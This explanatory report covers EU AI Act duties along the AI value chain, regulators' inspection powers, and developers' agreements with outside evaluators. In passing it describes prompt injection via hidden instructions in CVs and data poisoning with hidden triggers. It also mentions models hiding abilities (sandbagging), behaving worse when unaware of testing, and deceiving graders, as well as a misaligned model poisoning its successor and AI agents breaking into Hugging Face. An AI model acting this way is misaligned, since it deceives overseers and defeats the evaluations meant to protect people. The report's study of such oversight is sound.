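Smaller changes are harder to judge. Schnurr considers a system retrained on the latest year's applications, with slightly different results for different groups, and one whose user lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings. In a third case, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version and accuracy changes significantly. Whether that is a substantial modification depends largely on what the first assessment covered.

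The recruitment firm could plan for model upgrades by specifying in its first assessment that it will adopt a new version only if it passes a fixed set of accuracy, bias and security tests. A later upgrade would then be easier to defend as a planned change. But the first assessment would mean very little if the plan covered almost any future model.

Planning also doesn't help if the developer changes the model without telling the firm. The Act has few rules on how companies in a supply chain should notify one another of changes. Schnurr describes a similar problem in a hospital, where one system's risk scores set the alarm thresholds of another. An update that improves the first system may make the second one perform worse, even though nobody has changed the second.

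Many small updates can also add up to a large change. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic reassessments to catch this, while exempting routine updates. That would suit AI services well, because updates would still be compared with the version that was assessed.

### Answering for someone else's model

The recruitment firm is responsible for the whole screener, but it can't inspect the model inside. It can meet some of its duties using queries and its own records, but it depends on the developer for others.

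| Duty | What the firm can do itself | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks (Article 9) | Study how recruiters use the rankings | Risks that the developer has found, and its remedies |
| Check data (Article 10) | Compare its fine-tuning CVs with expected applicants | Information about the general training data |
| Measure accuracy (Article 15) | Test the finished screener on customers' CVs | Notice of changes to the model or filters |
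| Resist misleading inputs (Article 15) | Put hidden instructions in test CVs | Known weaknesses, and tests with the filters off |
| Guard against poisoning (Article 15) | Search its own fine-tuning data | Evidence of how the developer screened data and protected the weights |

Accuracy is the easiest of these to test, because the finished screener is what matters to applicants. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, agrees that a provider can in principle test the final system's performance independently. But information from suppliers can help the provider find the cause of a problem, and may expose vulnerabilities that tests of the whole system miss. Poisoning is the clearest example of such a vulnerability, because no practical number of test CVs can rule out a hidden trigger in the model.

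Article 25 is supposed to close this gap. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Its first paragraph lists three ways in which a company can become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

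Schnurr applies the third rule to a company that builds a CV filter on a general-purpose AI system. The recruitment firm would probably be a provider anyway, because it develops the screener and sells it under its own name. The third rule still matters because, if it applies, the original provider must give the firm specific help under paragraph 2. It may well apply, since the original provider usually sells a system rather than a bare model.

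Under paragraph 2, the original provider is no longer responsible as provider of the high-risk version, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Under the July amendments, this cooperation includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation".

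That phrase could be very useful to the firm, but the Act doesn't define it. The firm might reasonably ask for at least a fixed version of the model to test and a way to turn the filters off. "Targeted" suggests access for a particular compliance question, which might occasionally include output probabilities or fine-tuning. The firm seems unlikely to get a copy of the weights, since Article 25 also protects intellectual property and trade secrets.

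Under paragraph 2, the original provider does not have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A firm that turned it into one anyway would still have all the duties of a provider, and would probably also be in breach of its contract.

Paragraph 4 applies more broadly. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The July amendments added AI models by name to the list of supplied items.

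Suppliers of free and open-source components need no agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A small open-source program that extracts dates from CVs would therefore be exempt, but an openly published language model would not. Making an agreement for such a model could be awkward, because its developer may never learn who has downloaded it. The firm could keep its own copy of the weights, examine activations and prevent unannounced changes, but it would still depend on the developer for information about the training data.

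### Direct duties or a chain of contracts

Schnurr wrote both of his June 2026 papers for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. They predate the final amendments, but the main questions they raise about Article 25 remain open. The series received support or input from several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Microsoft supplies AI systems to other businesses, so it has an interest in how far suppliers' duties extend.

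Suppose the recruitment firm uses an assistant that another company has built on the model, rather than buying directly from the model's developer. Paragraph 4 mentions only an agreement between the provider of the high-risk system and the third party that supplies the component. This suggests the model's developer should deal directly with the recruitment firm, even though the two may have no contract.

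Schnurr thinks this would often be impractical. A system for analysing job applications might combine several agents, each with its own model, and call outside search services while it runs. The firm may not be able to identify all the suppliers, and some of them won't know that they are contributing to a hiring system. Recital 88, an explanatory passage in the Act, refers to components that the provider has "incorporated" into its system. This wording may support a narrower duty.

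Schnurr therefore prefers a chain, in which the firm makes an agreement with its immediate supplier, and that supplier gets what it needs from its own suppliers. The duties in paragraph 4 would apply only to a supplier with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This would be cheaper and would use existing relationships. But Schnurr acknowledges that the Act contains little about the earlier links in the chain, so the result would depend on private contracts.

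Information passes along a chain more easily than access does. The assistant's maker can forward a report on the model's known weaknesses, but if the maker has only black-box access, it can't let the firm fine-tune the model or inspect its activations. Those tests require an agreement with the company that controls the weights.

### Suppliers that exclude high-risk use

Paragraph 4 has no opt-out like the one in paragraph 2, so it is unclear whether a developer that forbids high-risk use must still help a firm that puts the developer's system into a CV screener.

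Schnurr argues that suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk use in their terms or contracts. Otherwise, rules meant for a few sensitive uses could burden companies that sell ordinary digital services to everyone. He would make an exception for a supplier that already has a contract concerning the high-risk system and whose conduct shows that it knew of and accepted that use. For example, a developer could not advertise its model for use in hiring and then rely on an exclusion in its terms to avoid helping.

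This compromise is sensible, but it has little support in the text. Lawmakers amended both paragraphs in July 2026 without adding an opt-out to paragraph 4. A developer that doesn't want these duties can refuse to sell to high-risk providers, which is clearer for everyone than selling to them under terms that nobody expects them to follow. The case is harder when a firm conceals what it is building, because it would be odd to require the developer to help with a use that it had forbidden and didn't know about.

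### How far Article 10 reaches into training data

Article 10 clearly covers the CVs the recruitment firm used for fine-tuning. It is less clear how much the firm must find out about the billions of words the developer originally trained the model on.

On a narrow reading, the quality rules apply only to data selected for the high-risk purpose, since it makes little sense to ask whether a large collection of web pages is representative of job applicants. On a broader reading, the rules also cover the original training data, because a prejudice against career gaps may come from that data and survive fine-tuning. Article 10 covers systems that use "techniques involving the training of AI models with data" and does not explicitly limit this to training by the provider.

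In practice, Schnurr takes a middle position. He proposes that a supplier that has trained a model should describe the type and general content of its training, validation and testing data separately, along with its quality checks and any correction for bias for each. The supplier could also provide any available records of what the data contains, known gaps and the results of bias tests. He offers this list as a starting point for discussion, and its exact scope is not yet settled.

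Such a description would help the firm decide what to test. But without access to the training data, the firm could not search it for test questions or a few hundred poisoned documents, and would have to trust that the developer had checked for them.

Schnurr suggests that a supplier could show its most sensitive information to an authority or a trusted third party instead of the firm. The Act provides no separate legal basis for either arrangement, but a contract could still let an outside evaluator inspect the developer's data and report only the relevant findings to the firm. The cost might be hard to justify for one recruitment firm, but many customers of the same developer could share the report.

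### Standards and contract terms still to come

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers. In June 2026 it was also preparing guidelines on value-chain responsibilities and substantial modification. Neither the terms nor the guidelines seem to have appeared by early December. Until they do, the recruitment firm has to negotiate its own terms, such as notice of updates and access to older versions, often with a much larger company.

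*Harmonised standards*, technical standards written at the Commission's request, are also late. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament's note, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

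The recruitment firm can assess its own screener even without the missing standards, although it has less guidance on what counts as appropriate accuracy. The provider of a biometric system must use a notified body if there are no standards or common specifications to follow. Unless the remaining standards arrive in time, more biometric systems will therefore need outside assessment, while hiring tools still will not.

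## Who tests the general-purpose model under the EU AI Act, and who may inspect it

The developer of the general-purpose model inside the CV screener has its own duties under the AI Act. These have applied since August 2025, more than two years before the rules for hiring tools will apply. The recruitment firm cannot assume that these duties give it a thoroughly tested model to build on, because the Act requires testing only for the most advanced models, and those tests concern much larger dangers than an unfair shortlist.

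### What every developer must document

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its July 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes about 10²³ operations, so the model in the screener is probably far above the threshold.

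The European Commission's *Article 53* lists what the provider of such a model must do:

- Keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- Give information to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content it used for training.

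The recruitment firm gets the second of these packages, but the evaluation results are in the first. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of the firm's package, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. Test results are not on the list, so a developer could supply every item without telling the firm how often the model misreads a document or whether it scores men and women alike.

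The firm has a better argument under the general standard in Article 53, which requires the developer to give it enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet its own obligations. A developer that knows its model marks down applicants with career gaps would find it hard to justify leaving that out. But Article 53 doesn't require the developer to look for such a fault, and it protects trade secrets.

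Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either package if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a firm using an older model may have to wait until then for documentation.

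A firm that doesn't get the information it is owed can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks for a reasoned explanation and, where possible, evidence. Complainants have to identify themselves, which may deter a small firm that depends on the developer. The channel covers only Articles 53 to 55, so a firm could not use it to complain solely about a developer's refusal to give technical access under Article 25.

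### Tests for systemic risk

The Act requires testing only for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below that level. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and may argue that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests.

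*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the systemic risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the products that other companies build on those models.

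Most large developers follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way of showing that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that they must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

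Bias in hiring arguably belongs here too. If hundreds of hiring tools used a model that marked down career gaps, the harm would be widespread and would affect fundamental rights. The Code requires developers to consider risks to non-discrimination when they look for further systemic risks. It also lists "discriminatory bias" and "lack of performance reliability" as possible sources of such risks.

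A systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a much weaker model could have the same bias in hiring. A developer could therefore reasonably conclude that neither hiring bias nor inaccuracy in reading CVs is a systemic risk, and test for neither. Even a developer that did test for them would be unlikely to use this firm's instructions or its customers' hiring criteria.

For the risks they do cover, the Code's tests are fairly demanding. Testers must try the model with the kind of software and tools people are likely to use with it. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. This lets the AI Office see whether a low risk depends on a filter, which a test of the finished service can't show. The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen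 inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

### When a firm that changes a model becomes its provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, the recruitment firm is very unlikely to have taken on a model developer's duties, in addition to its own, by fine-tuning the developer's model on 10,000 CVs. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that takes a third of the computing power used to train the original.

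Suppose the original took 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. If the model has 100 billion parameters and the average CV has 1,000 tokens, one pass through the 10,000 CVs takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The firm would have to do more than 500,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. If the developer doesn't disclose how much compute it used for training, the firm can use a third of 10²³ floating-point operations as the threshold instead, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Even the lower of these is more than 5,000 times the compute the firm used.

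Computing power is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much someone has changed a model. Che and colleagues recovered suppressed knowledge from a small model with a few steps of fine-tuning. Someone who did the same to a far more capable model could make it much more dangerous while staying well below the one-third threshold. CMS describes that threshold as a rule of thumb, which would leave the Commission free to treat that person as a provider anyway. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed a third. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

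A company that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes and the new training data, and can leave the rest to the original developer. The recruitment firm stays below the threshold, but it is still responsible for its fine-tuning as the provider of a high-risk system.

### When outsiders must evaluate the model

Article 55 doesn't specify who should carry out the evaluations, so a developer could do them all itself. But the Code of Practice requires companies that have signed it to have independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate a model with systemic risk before its release. The outsiders need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and good information security.

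*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rule on outside evaluation. Meta has not signed, so it has to show the Commission by other means that it complies.

A signatory can do without outsiders if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to the risk in question. Suppose a developer releases a cheaper version of a model it already sells. The cheaper version qualifies under three conditions:

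- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- No known difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work on minor variants, and it isn't available for a model that clearly outperforms its predecessors in a dangerous field. However, low scores are reassuring only if the testers brought out the model's real abilities. The reference model may also be one that no outsider has examined, because any model released before the Code appeared in July 2025 qualifies if the developer knows enough about it and has no good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

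A signatory may also go ahead if it can't find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how large this allowance should be.

Outside testing continues after release, again with an exception for similarly safe models. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its raw reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on matters such as user privacy and disclosure. They can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This limit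 addresses a common weakness of contracted audits, where the company that pays can often prevent publication.

### What counts as adequate access

The Code's main requirement is that evaluators get "adequate" access to the model. This may include, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, raw output scores, the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant training data, earlier test results and the system prompt where these are appropriate to the risk and the method. The Code considers at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues, who describe the requirement as "appropriate" rather than "adequate" access, object that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice. Their three access levels are an attempt to fill the gap.

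The Code's standards for evaluations help define "adequate", because the access must be adequate for evaluations that meet them. Evaluators must minimise the risk that a model hides its abilities, and must be at least as good at drawing them out as the people who might misuse it. If those people could fine-tune the model, testers who can only send prompts will not match them. Fine-tuning was also the better remedy for hidden abilities in UK AISI's sandbagging game. So there is a good case that adequate access often includes fine-tuning, even though the list doesn't mention it.

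The developer initially decides what access is adequate for outside evaluators, and it must weigh deeper access against the risk of leaks. Its report to the AI Office must describe the access and resources the evaluators received, unless the evaluators provide that information themselves. The report must also state whether their findings influenced the decision to release the model.

### Inspecting the CV screener

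Once the high-risk rules apply, a *market surveillance authority* in an EU country will supervise the screener. Under *Article 74* of the AI Act, the recruitment firm must give this authority full access to the screener's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as the authority needs them to do its work. An inspector could search the 10,000 CVs and the recruiters' ratings for signs that recruiters marked older applicants down.

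Authorities also have the powers in Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product surveillance. For example, they can obtain a product under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the AI Act allows them to do this remotely. An inspector posing as an ordinary employer would get the same service as other customers.

To see the source code, the authority must show that it needs the code to assess whether the screener meets the requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the firm's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Article 74 doesn't mention weights, and the Commission's rules for inspecting models list weights and source code separately, so the authority's power to see source code may not extend to weights. This makes little difference for the screener, because the firm doesn't have the model's weights.

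Suppose the authority finds that the screener marks down career gaps even with neutral instructions and criteria, and wants to know whether the developer had seen this in its own tests. The developer has a duty to cooperate, so the authority can ask it. If the authority has made all appropriate efforts to get the information and still can't finish its investigation, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office under Article 75 of the AI Act. The AI Office can then enforce access to the information, and must give the authority whatever it considers relevant within 30 days of the request.

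This helps when a developer won't answer, but may not help if the developer never tested for career gaps. The authority receives information about the model but doesn't get to test it. According to the text of the Act on ai-act-law.eu, the authority can ask the Commission to use its stronger powers where this is necessary and proportionate. Those powers are also limited.

Some countries have also been slow to organise their side. EU members had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* named a single point of contact for only eight of the 27, and three of those eight were still awaiting final approval. (The list may have lagged behind the appointments.)

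### Inspecting the model

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate a model to check whether the developer has met its obligations, if requests for information have not been enough. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel.

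A biased hiring tool doesn't fit either purpose well. The AI Office might still have grounds to evaluate the model for compliance with Article 53 if it suspected that the developer had left a known bias out of its documentation for downstream firms. Without such a suspicion, there may be no authority that can test the model for the bias that affects applicants.

When the AI Office has grounds to evaluate a model, it can obtain extensive access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the kinds of access that the Commission may demand, including the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the developer must ensure that no technical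 restriction materially impedes the evaluation.

With this access, the Commission could fine-tune a model to look for hidden abilities, or suppress the model's awareness of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. The Commission can ask for weights without first exhausting shallower methods, which an authority must do before it asks for a hiring tool's source code. The access only has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. The AI Office may, but need not, first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

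The Commission may also order the developer to switch off logging of the inspectors' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the test questions private. But both sides might want those logs if the developer later disputes the results, so the Commission will have to keep good records of its own.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test the model. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer concerned or other developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. But much of the experience of testing unreleased models belongs to organisations that work by agreement with AI companies, and those agreements will count against them. The developer can send the Commission its objections to an expert.

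The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for refusing access, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

It is less clear whether these powers cover a model that a company uses only for research. The amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks that come from developing them. According to the Commission's FAQ, some internal uses also count as placing a model on the market, such as using it in processes essential for providing a service to other people.

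The AI Office could probably demand access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the agents in the Hugging Face break-in, if that model is available in the EU. The Office would have a harder time arguing that it could inspect the unreleased research model that most of the agents ran on.

### When one company makes both the model and the system

Since the July amendments, the AI Office has been the only supervisor of many AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or another company in its group. If the model's developer launched its own CV screener, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would supervise the recruitment firm's very similar product.

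Under Article 75, national authorities supervise several kinds of AI system even when one company makes both the model and the system: AI in regulated products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. Recruitment systems are not among these exceptions. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model, which presumably includes Grok on X.

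The AI Office has the powers of a national authority, and some additional ones, over the systems it supervises. *Article 75a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the Office's officials to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. They can also order a company to give access to its system, explain how it works and keep any data they may need later. The right to enter premises applies only within the EU, which limits its use against developers whose main offices are in California.

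| Who inspects | What | How deep the access goes | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority | The recruitment firm's screener | Documentation and datasets | Necessary for its work |
| National authority | The same screener | Source code | Other methods exhausted or insufficient |
| AI Office | A screener sold by the model's own developer | As above, plus orders for access and explanations | Source code only under the same condition |
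| AI Office | The model in either screener | Weights, hosting infrastructure, access equal to staff's | A question of compliance or systemic risk |

One office could compare the behaviour of the developer's own screener with what it knows about the model. For the recruitment firm's screener, that knowledge has to pass between two authorities, and the national one has to know what to ask for. Even an ordinary employer that used the developer's screener would still answer to a national authority for its own conduct.

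The AI Office is also responsible for the conformity assessment of systems in its charge that need an outside check before sale. It must delegate this work to notified bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays them directly. This seems to remove the provider's freedom to choose its assessor. It will mostly affect biometric systems, since AI in regulated products usually stays with national authorities and hiring tools need no outside assessor.

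### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, but it intends to begin with talks rather than inspections. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice. The AI Office had been holding these talks with developers for a year and planned to intensify them. If talks are not sufficient, it may turn to formal requests, evaluations and fines.

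Talks can settle misunderstandings quickly, and developers may be more open in them than under threat of a fine. But talks provide much weaker evidence than an evaluation if the AI Office learns only what a developer chooses to tell it. Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission in a letter to use them confidently. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

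The Commission has used other laws to investigate AI products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok. That case falls under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and let the Commission act before its AI Act powers took effect.

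Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 people, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Those teams must read developers' reports, answer national authorities within 30 days, and supervise products as well as models. One evaluation with access to weights could occupy several specialists for weeks. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

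## Outside evaluators admitted by AI developers

The AI Office can demand a model's weights, but most outsiders who test an unreleased model do so with its developer's permission. The developer chooses the testers, decides what they may see and for how long, and usually has some say in what they publish. Anyone without an agreement has to wait for the release and then test the commercial service, with its filters and request limits.

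In the autumn of 2026 several AI companies promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to that of its own staff. This would be far more access than evaluators were used to.

### What evaluators received in 2025

In a survey answer published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and with independent labs such as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It also said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams apply their own methods and reach their own conclusions about a particular capability. For GPT-5, they looked at unsupervised work on long tasks, scheming, deception, the planning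 of laboratory work, and hacking.

Evaluators could usually query the model, and sometimes read its raw reasoning, but not examine its activations, gradients or weights. Charnock and colleagues add that developers gave evaluators limited information, much of which they couldn't verify, and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

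A week may be long enough to run existing tests, but it leaves the evaluator little time to find out whether a strange result comes from a fault in the model or in the test. Short deadlines can therefore lead to false alarms as well as missed dangers.

Even with more time to test the final version, outside evaluators would still miss what happens inside the company. Apollo Research gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor long before the public can use either model.

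For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined AI companies rather than single models, and it designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of before each release. Each participating company provided its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company before writing the public one. The public report gave readers a much wider view than a pre-release test does, but it could include only the non-public facts that the companies had approved.

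### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has a standard for their work called AEF-1. It sets "minimum operating conditions", including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

AEF-1 sensibly ties an evaluator's access to the question being studied. An evaluator measuring how often a model misreads a document may only need to query the model, whereas one looking for deliberate underperformance would probably need to fine-tune it. But Charnock and colleagues point out that AEF-1 doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary, so an evaluator and a developer could both accept the standard and still disagree about whether fine-tuning is needed.

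### The September pledges and the open letter

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face break-in had come out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft publicly supported embedding outsiders too.

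"Employee-like" is a vague promise, because employees differ. An engineer who trains models can see a great deal that an accountant can't. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to make the idea more precise in an open letter on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Stephen Casper and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of models. They set five conditions:

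- *Independence.* The company must not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. The evaluator has full editorial control.
- *Different viewpoints.* The company admits several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- *Transparency.* Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
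- *Protection from retaliation.* Evaluators need protection against lawsuits, and funding that won't disappear if they criticise the company.
- *Access.* Evaluators see what senior staff doing comparable risk assessments see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can also talk to relevant staff one-on-one.

The fifth condition specifies which employee to compare an evaluator with. The letter also cites AEF-1 as an example of suitable terms and lists METR, SecureBio and Transluce among its early adopters.

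A few days later GovAI suggested starting with the monitoring of agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of the models. It recommended continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months.

### OpenAI's principles and the White House Accord

On 22 September, OpenAI published its own principles, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. The principles rely heavily on the idea of a *safety claim*, a specific statement about a model that evidence can support or undermine. Whoever makes the claim should state which risks it concerns, what it assumes and where it stops applying. A safety case combines such claims to argue that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately.

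OpenAI wants outsiders to assess these safety cases for training, testing, internal use and public release. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions, and whether training rewarded deception. Separately, assessors with grey-box access would test whether safeguards withstand attack.

The principles give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and allow it to request redactions. A delay is easier to justify for a flaw that attackers could exploit than for a finding that staff ignored warnings, which would be of little use to an attacker.

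Outside evaluators may not have much of a safety case to assess yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. But OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

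Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On that description, the Accord is a much weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could keep it by giving a testing firm a week of queries, as in 2025.

### OpenAI's four agreements

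On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of models).

| Organisation | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, some researchers | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
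| Goodfire | A model's internals, to monitor training and find faults | Its researchers analyse internals with Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | Public, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
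| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; a handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Public report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask for evidence to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

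The terms are stricter about what Apollo Research learns in conversation. It can't publish this information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an OpenAI researcher mentions that the team saw a model deceiving its grader and carried on. If the records don't show this and OpenAI won't confirm it, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also lets the company decide whether some of the most useful evidence is published.

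OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it and design new experiments as it goes. Choosing the largest run so far is reasonable because it gives OpenAI little freedom to pick one that went well. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's six-week pilot in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and office space. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

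The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on such a model. If Transluce found a similar danger in another internal-only model, the committee would receive the full findings, but the public would not.

Goodfire's work may be very useful, but it is closer to debugging than to an independent assessment. Its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

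### How the agreements compare with the pledge

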